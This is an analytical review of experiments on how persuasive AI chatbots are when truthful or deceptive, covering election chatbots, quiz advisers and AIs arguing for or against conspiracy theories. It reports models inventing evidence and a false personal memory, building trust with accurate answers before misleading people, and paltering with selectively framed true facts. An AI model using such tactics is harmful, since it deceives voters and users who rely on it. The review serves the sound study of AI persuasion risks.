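A Perplexity model with web access rated the accuracy of the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues checked this method in two ways.

The researchers first had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had assessed. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62. This is a good result, but news articles differ from campaign messages, and the version of the model tested here (Sonar Pro) was not the one that scored the US conversations (Sonar Huge).

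The second check used 80 statements from the US experiment. 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans read the model's verdicts and rated how far they agreed, with about 20 people judging each verdict. The average rating was on the side of agreement for all 80. This makes it unlikely that the scores simply reflect a bias against Trump. It is weaker evidence that each score was right, because people saw the verdict before judging it and may have deferred to it.

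Another problem in the published examples is that the model sometimes marked messages down for being one-sided. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and ethical leadership, partly because the passage was "subjective and heavily biased". It gave 20 to a passage defending Trump's education policy, which told the story of a Las Vegas mother, named as Diana Reyes, whose son had benefited from a school voucher. In its explanation, the model criticized the story for leaving out the policy's drawbacks but did not address whether Reyes exists, which is the more important question for a study of deception.

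The Canadian scores support the same conclusion. Messages written under the no-facts prompt scored about 76 on average, compared with 81 for the ordinary prompt, even though they contained far fewer factual claims that could be wrong. The scores probably measure a mixture of false claims, exaggeration and slant.

### Lower accuracy on the right

In the US, the pro-Trump chatbot's messages scored 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The gap was widest at the start of the conversation. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the first messages scored about 88 for the pro-Harris chatbot and 53 for the pro-Trump one, and the last messages about 92 and 83.

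Lin and colleagues tested whether this was peculiar to one system by giving 12 other models the opening texts of 400 participants and scoring the replies for accuracy. Every model was less accurate when arguing for Trump, by an estimated 49 points overall. The most accurate of the 12, Qwen2.5-72b, averaged 62, and GPT-4o without web search averaged 54. The system used in the experiment scored 66 for its first messages, so searching the web probably helped.

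The differences were much smaller elsewhere. With the ordinary prompt, messages for Poilievre in Canada scored about two points lower than messages for Carney, and messages for Nawrocki in Poland scored about six points lower than messages for Trzaskowski. In both countries, the difference was in the same direction for every model tested. In Massachusetts, where the prompts did not mention facts or accuracy, the median score was 90, with no significant difference between the two sides.

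The supplement calls the pro-Trump chatbot "much more dishonest" than the pro-Harris one, but both had the same instructions, and the scores measure accuracy, not honesty. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai of the University of Amsterdam, who had reviewed the paper, offered a different explanation in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, writing that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model trained on fewer accurate arguments for a candidate may use poor ones instead. It may also repeat false claims made by the candidate or his supporters. The experiments do not show which of these happened, or how much of the difference came from the scoring method.

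### Whether the inaccurate chatbots gained anything

Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasiveness. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and if anything slightly less. In the US, conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. The researchers take these results as a sign that dishonesty may have limited benefits.

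The election experiments randomised which candidate a chatbot supported, but not how accurate it was. They therefore do not support a conclusion as firm as the subheading in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which says that chatbots persuade people just as well with lies as with the truth. The less accurate chatbot also argued for a different candidate, used different material and most needed to win over a different group of voters, the other candidate's supporters. Suppose Harris supporters were harder to move than Trump supporters, and this reduced the pro-Trump chatbot's effect by two points. If its false claims added one point, its effect would still be smaller than the pro-Harris chatbot's, and the false claims would look useless even though they had helped.

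Comparing countries does not solve the problem. The US had the largest difference in accuracy and the smallest shifts in opinion, but it also had the best-known candidates.

The Canadian study comes closer to a fair test because it randomly assigned voters to models that differed in accuracy but argued for the same candidates. Llama's messages scored about four points higher for accuracy than DeepSeek's, and the models did not differ significantly in persuasion. But that accuracy gap is small, and the models also differ in style and in the evidence they use. An experiment would need a much wider gap to detect a modest benefit from lying.

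One reviewer asked the researchers either to compare models thoroughly or to vary the models' safeguards systematically, and also suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation to see how it affected persuasion. In response, the researchers varied the model in Canada and Poland and compared the accuracy of the 12 other models, but they did not vary the safeguards. They called the suggestion about misinformation interesting and left it to future work, adding to their draft that it "remains unclear whether dishonest persuasion is more effective than using accurate information".

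### One campaign's chatbot for each voter

These experiments had chatbots for opposing sides, but each participant talked with only one. A Harris supporter who heard a doubtful claim about Trump's economic record could judge it only by what they already knew. The pro-Harris chatbot could have searched the web and disputed the claim, but it wasn't part of that conversation.

The 2.9-point difference in the US therefore does not predict what would happen if one voter heard both chatbots.

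## Questions with a right answer: truthful and deceptive advisers

In the election experiments, the chatbots' accuracy differed unintentionally, and there was no right answer about which candidate a voter should prefer. Quiz questions avoid both problems because researchers know the right answer. They can tell an adviser to argue for or against it, count how many people end up wrong, and pay participants for being right.

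Quiz experiments still test whether the AI's answer is true more directly than whether the AI is honest. In the two main sets of experiments, the AI was allowed to lie whichever answer it defended, so neither set includes a strictly honest persuader. In practice, the AI rarely needed to lie for the right answer. Jones and colleagues had another AI label their conversations, and it found false statements in 7 percent of those where the persuader defended the right answer and 94 percent of those where it defended the wrong one.

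### Paid persuaders, human and AI

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who could earn a bonus. The study ran in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans, some as quiz takers and some as persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others discussed each question with Claude or a human persuader. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

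For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers therefore encountered both truthful and deceptive persuasion from the same partner, on different questions. They knew that the partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

The questions included ordinary trivia, questions with an invented wrong answer, and forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Persuaders saw the right answer to everything except the forecasts, for which they saw the recent trend. Claude's prompt allowed it to lie and instructed it to always pretend to be helping. In one conversation, Claude said that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, the reverse of the truth. It claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

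| Persuader | Answer the persuader argued for | Quiz takers who followed the persuader (percent) | Correct answers (percent) | Change from taking the quiz alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 70.2 | |
| Claude | Right | 88.6 | 82.4 | +12.2 |
| Claude | Wrong | 45.7 | 55.1 | −15.1 |
| Human | Right | 85.1 | 78.0 | +7.8 |
| Human | Wrong | 35.4 | 62.4 | −7.8 |

The third and fourth columns do not match exactly because of the forecasts. For these, the third column counts whether people followed or rejected the recent trend as the persuader wanted, while the fourth uses what actually happened.

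Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and its lead was larger for wrong answers. People chose the answer Claude argued for about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong, but most of that gap reflects what people already knew, since those who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude lowered accuracy when arguing for wrong answers slightly more than it raised accuracy when arguing for right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

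Even this comparison depends on how many people were open to persuasion. Only 30 percent of answers were wrong to begin with, so Claude corrected about two in five of the wrong answers but made only about one in five of the right ones wrong. By that measure, truthful persuasion had an advantage. But suppose that 40 percent of the answers came from people who knew the answer and the other 60 percent were guesses, half of them correct. Claude would then have had as many guessers to persuade in one direction as in the other, and the advantage would disappear.

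The results also depended on which questions were counted. When the researchers removed 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people got right on their own, Claude's effect was 15.3 points towards the right answer and 10.9 points towards the wrong one. When they removed the forecasts instead, the effects were about 14 and 19 points. The quiz is strong evidence that an AI can mislead people who are trying to be accurate, but it does not show whether truth or falsehood persuades better.

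### What changed in the later version

The latest version of the paper has a new title, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, and adds a second experiment, in which 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took it alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts.

On the questions that both experiments used, 34.7 percent of people followed DeepSeek to the wrong answer and 40.0 percent followed Claude. For right answers, the figures were 91.9 and 94.0 percent. Neither difference was significant, although Claude was significantly more persuasive when the researchers combined the results for right and wrong answers. The original results for Claude and the human persuaders did not change.

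To explain the AI's success, the researchers at first emphasised that Claude wrote longer messages with more difficult words. In the later version, they also point to its confident style. Humans used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40 percent more often than the AIs, which used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". If confidence persuades, an honest adviser is at a disadvantage whenever the evidence is uncertain, because only the honest adviser has to admit the uncertainty.

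Claude led the humans by about 13 points on the first question of the quiz, and its lead shrank by roughly one point per question. People may have become suspicious of its confident claims or tired of its style.

### Advisers with a track record

The partners in that quiz switched between right and wrong answers at random, so quiz takers had no reliable record to judge them by. Jones and colleagues gave their advisers a track record. Participants answered 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, to test its influence.

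Some participants received feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the AI changed people's minds in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before (percent) | Half right before (percent) | Always wrong before (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure of their answer | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: participants unsure of their answer | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
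| 3: participants confident and correct | Yes | 67 | | 21 |
| 3: participants confident and correct | No | 38 | | 48 |
| 4: participants mostly confident | Yes | 90 | 55 | |

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with samples of 123, 128 and 420. The third split its participants into eight groups of 39 to 61 people, some of whom saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fourth experiment recruited 386 adults online, including people who acted as human advisers. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy.

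People learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong when they got feedback, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the third experiment was not statistically significant, so it does not show that a bad record made the AI more persuasive.

In the final conversation of the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer to the question that the participant had been most confidently right about. After four accurate conversations, the AI talked 67 percent of people out of their correct answer if they had received feedback confirming its accuracy, and 38 percent if they had not. Feedback protected people from an adviser that always misled them, but it made them easier to mislead when the adviser had been truthful four times before lying. A campaign chatbot could use the same tactic by being accurate about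 whatever voters can easily check before misleading them about something else.

Feedback did not fully protect people from a consistently deceptive AI either. In the first experiment, people who had seen the AI get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent of them still followed its advice on a question they were unsure about. They were about as likely to think its wrong answers were mistakes as to think it had been instructed to mislead them.

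### When the truth had an advantage

To test whether the AI was more persuasive when it was right, Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the AI's answer did not depend on its record. When the AI disagreed with a participant, it changed their mind 81 percent of the time if it argued for the right answer and 71 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong one.

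This gap grew with the participant's confidence. In a statistical model, it was about one percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident in their original answer and about 17 points for people who were 90 percent confident. Most of the change came from people who had been right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the AI's predicted success rate with them fell from 82 to 60 percent. For people who had been wrong, it fell only from 83 to 77 percent. Confidence seems to have helped mainly when it rested on real knowledge, but 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

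The advantage also appeared only in conversation. In the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the AI won 81 percent of early disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. When people saw only a one-line hint giving the supposed answer, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. Discussion may give people a chance to notice that an argument doesn't work.

Sometimes the AI helped them notice by failing to argue the side it was assigned. It argued that side in about 95 percent of conversations when the answer was wrong and 98 percent when it was right. By a separate count, it conceded the point in 8 percent of conversations about wrong answers and in only one of 1,467 about right answers. It conceded in more than half of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer to a puzzle about sourdough starter. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded,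 the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence became slightly stronger.

This weakness may be disappearing. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that had caused the most trouble. When it argued for wrong answers, it made misleading statements in 84 percent of conversations, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

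Only 1.4 percent of conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, presumably because the advisers were free to lie. Misleading statements were associated with greater success, but this is weak evidence that they caused it. The researchers did not assign them at random, and human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

### Sincere and insincere human advisers

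The AI advisers' dishonest arguments were mostly the same ones that reached a wrong conclusion. Dishonesty and error were easier to separate for the human advisers in the fourth experiment, who had answered the questions themselves before the researchers told them which answer to defend. Some defended a wrong answer they believed, and others defended a right answer they had rejected.

| Human adviser's own earlier answer | Success when defending the right answer (percent) | Success when defending the wrong answer (percent) |
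|---|---|---|
| Same as the one defended | 56 | 43 |
| Different from the one defended | 74 | 26 |

Advisers who defended their own answer succeeded 50 percent of the time, and those who argued against it 48 percent. Sincerity made no difference on average, but advisers did worst when defending a wrong answer they had rejected. They may have found it hard to lie convincingly, or the flaws in the wrong answer may have been obvious to both sides.

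The table covers only 123 conversations, and the pattern was of borderline statistical significance, though somewhat clearer when the researchers included earlier conversations. Some advisers who argued against their first answer may not have been lying, because defending the other side may have changed their minds. Still, the result suggests that an adviser who sincerely believes a false conclusion can be more persuasive than one who lies for it, at least when the adviser is human.

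### Earlier results on deceptive explanations

In the 2024 experiment by Danry and colleagues, 1,192 participants gave 23,840 responses judging headlines and trivia statements. Deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and false verdicts from the AI were more persuasive with an explanation than without one. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), also reported that people found logically invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the deception.

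The later quizzes do not confirm a general advantage for deception. Schoenegger and colleagues found effects of similar size in both directions, and Jones and colleagues found either no significant difference or an advantage for the truth.

Some of the disagreement may come from the labelling problem in the 2024 experiment, which counted a correct explanation about flight recorders as deceptive. Some may arise because a person who already believes a true headline cannot move far after reading an honest explanation of why it is true. The format also differed, since Danry and colleagues' participants read a fixed explanation, while those in the later experiments could question the adviser. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when people could question it.

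### From quizzes to voters

Both later teams warn that their results may not apply to subjects on which people have strong commitments. Voters differ from quiz takers in at least three relevant ways, some of which favour truthful advisers and others deceptive ones.

Voters seldom find out quickly whether a political claim was accurate. If a chatbot says that a tax cut will raise wages, the evidence may take years to arrive, and economists may still disagree about what caused the change. This lack of feedback mostly hurts an honest persuader, which cannot easily earn a reputation for accuracy, while a persistent liar keeps its influence. But it also makes it harder for a deceptive persuader to build trust with true statements and then use that trust to get a lie believed.

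Party loyalty makes many voters confident, but unlike the knowledge that helped quiz takers resist false answers, this confidence protects false beliefs as well as true ones. A voter can be certain that crime has risen because their party says so. Changing a political belief can also lose someone the approval of friends, a risk that changing a quiz answer doesn't carry. Loyalty would therefore help an honest chatbot defend accurate beliefs that its own side's supporters already hold, but make it harder to correct the other side's supporters.

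Voters can also hear from a rival, which participants in these quizzes could not. This difference is the most likely to help an honest persuader, whose corrections could supply some of the missing feedback. However, the feedback that worked in the quizzes came from the experimenters, whom participants had little reason to doubt. A rival campaign wants the voter's support, so a loyal voter may dismiss its chatbot's corrections even when they are right.

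## Conspiracy theories: the same models arguing for and against

Conspiracy theories are closer to politics than quiz questions are, because many concern governments or elections and people who half-believe one seldom get an authoritative answer. Costello and colleagues ran four studies with 3,996 Americans, published in January 2026 and revised in July. Some participants talked with an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory (which the researchers call "bunking"), and others talked with an AI that argued against one ("debunking").

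Each of the four studies gave both sides the same instructions about lying. Three allowed both to lie, and the other told both to use only accurate arguments. None tested a contest in which only one side lies, which a campaign is more likely to face.

### Participants who were undecided

Earlier research had concentrated on debunking. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI talk with people who already believed a conspiracy theory. They expected it to do well because it had broad knowledge to draw on and could answer the particular evidence each believer found convincing. But firm believers are unsuitable for comparing the effects of arguments for and against a theory, because someone who rates it at 95 out of 100 can move down by 95 points and up by only five.

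For the new studies, the researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to give their reasons for both belief and doubt. An AI classifier screened out firm believers and sceptics, who had one chance to try again. Participants then rated how confident they were that the theory was true, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75, which left everyone room to move up or down.

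The theories included a plot to kill John F. Kennedy, government involvement in the attacks of 11 September 2001, election fraud and cover-ups by drug companies. Some participants chose the origin of COVID-19, which scientists still dispute, so an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory may occasionally have been right. The classifier also accepted loosely related subjects, such as sightings of legendary animals.

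The researchers randomly assigned each person to bunking or debunking. Participants knew they were talking with an AI and could send it up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

Choosing undecided people makes the comparison fairer, but the results may not apply to people with firm views. In the first three studies, debunking was less effective relative to bunking among people who were more inclined to believe in conspiracies generally. Political ideology made a difference only in the first study.

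The lack of a control group could also distort the comparison. Suppose people became two points more sceptical just by thinking about a theory for a few minutes. An AI that really lowered belief by 10 points would then appear to lower it by 12, and one that raised belief by 14 would appear to raise it by 12.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) did use control groups, in two debunking experiments on recent political violence. Participants described a conspiracy theory about either the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. After talking with the debunking AI, participants' belief was 7.0 points (Trump) and 7.5 points (Kirk) lower than that of people who had chatted about something irrelevant. It was also 5.6 and 6.5 points lower than that of people who had read a fixed list of information,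 so reading the facts alone reduced belief much less than the conversation did.

These effects are smaller than the debunking effects of 11 to 13 points in the first three studies by Costello and colleagues. Drift might explain part of the gap, but so might the recency of the events, since an AI has less evidence about a new story.

### When both sides could lie

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the AI to lie and invent evidence. Study 3 also used the standard version but told it to be truthful. The table shows how far each AI moved people in the direction it argued for.

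| Study | Version of GPT-4o | Instruction to both sides | Bunking (points) | Debunking (points) | Claim accuracy, bunking | Claim accuracy, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most safeguards removed | May lie | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2 | Standard | May lie | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3 | Standard | Must be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 90 | 91 |

The accuracy figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 100. A Perplexity model with web access did the scoring, as in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. Here, though, it scored each factual claim separately, which should have made it less likely to mark down a message merely for being one-sided.

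In the first two studies, the AI was about as effective at arguing for conspiracy theories (bunking) as against them (debunking). GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards did not stop it from promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers asked it to. The bunking AI was less accurate in both studies. In Study 1, 19.7 percent of its claims scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 10.0 percent for the debunking AI.

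As in the election experiments, the false claims may still have made a difference. The bunking AI nearly always defended a false conclusion, and it may have done as well as the debunking AI only because it could invent evidence.

Debunking produced more shifts of 40 points or more than bunking did. A person who started at 50 would have to finish at 10 or below to move that far, so debunking more often left people nearly certain that the theory was false. Since the average shifts were about the same, the rest of the debunking group must have moved somewhat less than the rest of the bunking group. Debunking may have produced more large shifts because a single fact can rule a theory out, for example if the supposed plotter was in prison at the time, while it usually takes many suggestive facts to make a secret plot seem certain.

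### The truth constraint

In Study 3, the researchers told both AIs to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the theory they were defending was false. This truth constraint cut the bunking effect to 4.6 points, well under half its size in Study 2. The debunking effect was 11.0 points, not significantly different from that in the earlier studies.

The constraint also raised the average accuracy of the bunking AI's claims from 77 to 90, level with the debunking AI's. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model had been deceiving deliberately, since it could identify which false claims to leave out once it was told not to lie. This reading is reasonable, and it suggests that many of the false claims in Study 2 were lies rather than honest errors. However, the model could also have improved its score by avoiding any claim that sounded doubtful, without identifying which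 ones were false.

Part of the drop in persuasion happened because the AI did not always argue the side it was assigned. An earlier version of the paper, which covers only the first three studies, gives slightly different estimates for Study 3, at 4.8 points for bunking and 11.2 for debunking. It reports that the AI argued its assigned side in 85.4 percent of bunking conversations and 99.3 percent of debunking conversations. In the bunking conversations where the AI did not argue for the theory, belief in it fell by an average of 14.4 points.

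These figures are enough to split the drop into two parts. If 14.6 percent of bunking conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.8, the compliant conversations must have raised belief by about 8 points. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop, from 11.9 points in Study 2 to about 8. Conversations in which the AI argued against its assigned side account for the rest, from about 8 to 4.8.

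The earlier version instead reports that the compliant conversations were 67 percent less effective than those in Study 2. That would leave an effect of only about 4 points, too low to fit the other figures. The researchers probably reported the share of the effect that remained rather than the share that was lost, because 67 percent of Study 2's 11.9 points is almost exactly 8. This would also explain the 58 percent reduction they report relative to Study 1, since 58 percent of that study's 13.6 points is also about 8.

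This split is only approximate. Costello and colleagues read 60 of the non-compliant conversations and found that the AI often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out the facts. But they say they measured compliance from the AI's first reply alone. If so, the AI probably began on the assigned side and reversed later in other conversations that were still counted as compliant, and reversals would explain more of the drop than this estimate suggests. The AI that judged compliance also agreed with human judges only 84 percent of the time in earlier tests, so its mistakes could distort a non-compliant group as small as 15 percent.

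The theories the AI gave up on may also have been the least plausible, which would have been hard to promote in any case. The researchers therefore also compared bunking and debunking using only theories that GPT-4o was willing to argue both for and against under the constraint. Bunking was still 3.2 points less effective than debunking, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 6.1. The constraint clearly hurts the side defending conspiracy theories, but there is much weaker evidence that truthful arguments for a true conclusion beat truthful arguments for a false one when the AI makes a real attempt at both.

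### Misleading with accurate claims

Even under the truth constraint, the bunking AI raised belief in theories that were mostly false, using claims almost as accurate as the debunking AI's. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering. An AI that cannot invent evidence can still pick out suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two unrelated facts side by side so they seem connected. For instance, it could truthfully report that a witness to an assassination died soon afterwards without mentioning that the witness was 84 and had been ill for years.

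The constraint banned false statements but allowed the AI to create false impressions. The bunking AI in Study 3 was therefore not an honest persuader, so the drop to 4.6 points does not measure how well an honest AI can argue for a conspiracy theory. The debunking AI under the same constraint was much closer to honest, although nobody checked whether it also misled people by leaving things out.

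Costello and colleagues also found that the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy in each study raised belief by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. In Study 1, the most accurate conversations were about as persuasive as the average one, even though the AI was free to lie.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bunking depends on false claims. If accurate bunking worked so well in Study 1, a rule that made all bunking accurate should have made it only slightly less persuasive in Study 3. The most accurate conversations may have been persuasive because they concerned the most plausible theories. Accuracy varied from one group of theories to another, and an AI can find plenty of true material for a theory that resembles something governments or companies have really done. High average accuracy also leaves room for one or two false claims,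 which may have been what persuaded people.

Nobody counted the misleading omissions in these conversations, so we can only infer the amount of paltering from the fact that the claims were accurate and people still became more confident in theories that were mostly false. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured slanted use of true facts more directly. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution wants someone to make a particular choice, such as a university that wants a student to enrol. Each scenario came with six facts, three for the choice and three against it. A model summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of the institution, and the researchers compared the two summaries.

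The models seldom left out unfavourable facts. GPT-5.4 covered favourable and unfavourable facts just as evenly when it worked for the institution as when it was neutral, but its wording changed. An AI judge scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the institution's goal, −1 if it worked against that goal and 0 if it was neutral. GPT-5.4's average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one fact in five moving from neutral to favourable wording, as when a cost of "up to $8,900" becomes "just $8,900". DeepSeek v4 had the largest overall slant when it reasoned before answering. Its wording score rose by 0.30, and it also put favourable facts first more often.

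These models had been told what the institution wanted, but none had been told to mislead anyone. The exercise probably understates what a bunking AI can do by omission, because these models had only six facts to choose from, while an AI arguing about the Kennedy assassination can choose from decades of testimony. However, Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether the slanted summaries misled readers.

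Models that are free to lie seem to have little need to mislead people with true statements alone, and the advisers in the quizzes by Jones and colleagues rarely did so. A rule against false claims may lead an AI to use methods that are harder for fact-checkers to catch, even though the rule makes the AI less persuasive overall.

### Four newer models

GPT-4o was already an old model when the first three studies appeared. In Study 4, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with their normal safeguards in place and permission to lie. They again found no consistent advantage for the truth across the models. The exception was GPT-5.2, which refused almost entirely to argue for conspiracy theories.

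GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can prevent its model from arguing for conspiracy theories on request. They do not show how persuasive the model's false arguments would have been, because an experiment cannot measure arguments the model never made. Any average that includes refusals reflects both how often the model refused and how persuasive it was when it complied.

Models from different developers vary considerably in their willingness to argue for harmful positions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These subjects are far more alarming than most conspiracy theories, so a model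 that refuses to recruit for a terrorist group may still argue that the moon landing was staged.

A campaign that wanted to lie could choose a model that would produce the lies, so one developer's safeguards would do little to protect voters unless other developers had similar ones. But if the most persuasive models, such as the Claude models that led the ranking by Chen and colleagues, also turn out to have the strictest safeguards against political falsehoods, a deceptive campaign would have to use a less persuasive one.

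Developers have since replaced all four models. By summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) was running safety tests on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and the developers have released newer models since then. How readily a particular model complied is therefore a poor guide to what a campaign could use at the next election. The finding that whether a model complies depends on its developer's choices will probably hold for longer.

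### What participants thought of the AI

In the abstract of the revised paper, Costello and colleagues report that people rated the bunking AI as more informative and collaborative than the debunking AI, and came away trusting AI more. In both Study 1 and Study 2, the bunking AI scored higher for new information and for collaboration, and the two AIs scored about the same for bias. In Study 2, trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. The truth constraint in Study 3 reduced some of these differences but did not reverse them.

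In the earlier version, the researchers reported that participants found the bunking AI's arguments stronger, but the revised abstract omits this result. Such ratings are a poor guide to persuasion, because participants in Study 2 preferred the bunking AI on several measures even though it changed their beliefs slightly less than the debunking AI did.

People may have liked the bunking AI because everyone in the studies had already said they had some sympathy for the theory. An AI that builds on a person's suspicions feels more like a partner than one that disputes them, which can feel like an opponent. The details of a conspiracy theory are also more likely to be new to people than the official account. Voters who enjoy talking with a deceptive chatbot may return to it, but a paid study with a single conversation cannot show whether they would.

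### What participants would post

Debunking's advantage over bunking was clearest in what people were willing to share. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory. Debunking made the outlook of these posts much more accurate, while bunking had little effect.

People who had become more confident in a conspiracy theory did not, on the whole, start promoting it. They may have worried about looking foolish if they told friends about a secret plot they were only 62 percent sure of. People for whom the AI had debunked the theory did not face that risk. Debunking also produced more very large shifts in belief, which may have contributed, because someone who is nearly certain is more likely to speak up than someone who has moved from 50 to 62 percent.

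Participants wrote these posts as a survey exercise, and they may have written what they thought the researchers wanted to read. Most people also rarely or never post about politics. The result still matters because a persuaded voter who tells 20 others helps a campaign more than one who tells nobody. If the result held in real life, debunking would spread further than bunking even when both changed the same number of minds.

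It is less certain to hold for party politics. Sharing a claim about a faked moon landing may embarrass people, but sharing a false claim about the opposing candidate can win them approval from their own side. The fear of looking foolish, which may have kept the bunked participants quiet, would then deter people much less.

### A truthful debunker and a lying bunker

Study 3 is a good test of a truth constraint that applies to everyone, as it would if a developer built it into a model for all its customers. The results suggest that customers promoting falsehoods would then lose far more persuasive power than those correcting them. In an election, however, an honest campaign might apply the constraint to its own chatbot but could not impose it on its opponent's.

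To represent that situation, an experiment would have to assign some people to an AI that argues against a conspiracy theory and must be truthful, and others to an AI that argues for it and may lie. Without such an experiment, the nearest available comparison is between two studies that used the same standard version of GPT-4o. In Study 3, the truthful AI arguing against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points. In Study 2, the AI that argued for them and was allowed to lie raised belief by 11.9 points.

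The lying bunker's lead of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. The earlier version of the paper gives a 95 percent interval of about 9.0 to 13.5 for the truthful debunker. If the researchers measured the lying bunker about as precisely, the real difference could be anything from four points in the bunker's favour to two points in the debunker's. The bunker in Study 1, which had most of its safeguards removed, led by 2.6 points, though this too may be chance.

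That calculation allows for chance but not for differences between the samples. Random assignment makes the groups within a study similar, but Study 2 and Study 3 recruited their participants separately. Across the first three studies, the average age of the groups ranged from 47 to 59. Participants also chose their own conspiracy theories, and those in one study may have chosen more plausible theories than those in another. If the people in Study 3 were harder to persuade, the truthful debunker would look weaker than it was.

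The debunking effect was close to 12 points in all three studies. This is some evidence that the samples were similar enough to compare, because a large difference between them would probably have changed the effect. But the truth constraint may also have changed it in Study 3. If honesty made the debunker less persuasive and the sample was easier to persuade, the two would have offset each other, and the effect could still have been close to 12 points.

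With that caution, the comparison suggests that a debunker loses little persuasive effect by being truthful. Its effect was 1.9 points lower in Study 3 than in Study 2, not a significant difference, while the bunker's was 7.3 points lower. This makes sense because the facts supported the debunker's side, so it had less need to make things up. Even when it was allowed to lie, its claims were 89 percent accurate on average.

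An honest political chatbot will often have a weaker case than an AI arguing that the moon landing was real. It may have to defend a policy whose effects are uncertain, or a candidate with a mixed record, and a ban on lying would hinder it more there. The AI that lied in support of conspiracy theories was also nearly always arguing for something false, whereas a lying chatbot in an election could be arguing for a reasonable policy.

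### Whether debunking would win a contest

The posts and the very large shifts give some support to Costello and colleagues' suggestion that debunking would have the advantage in a contest. So does their finding that participants in the bunking group, after talking with a second AI that corrected the first, typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. But as part of the second conversation, the researchers explained that the first AI may have lied, and a rival campaign could not say this with the same authority.

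The suggestion also depends on which chatbots people use. Ordinary chatbots would mostly be on the debunking side. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

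That test shows how chatbots behave when nobody has told them to mislead. In Study 2, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories, and it did so with its ordinary safeguards in place. A campaign could give its own chatbot similar instructions and offer it to supporters as a source of news. People who could choose between the bunking and debunking AIs might well prefer the bunking one, because participants in these studies found it more informative and collaborative.

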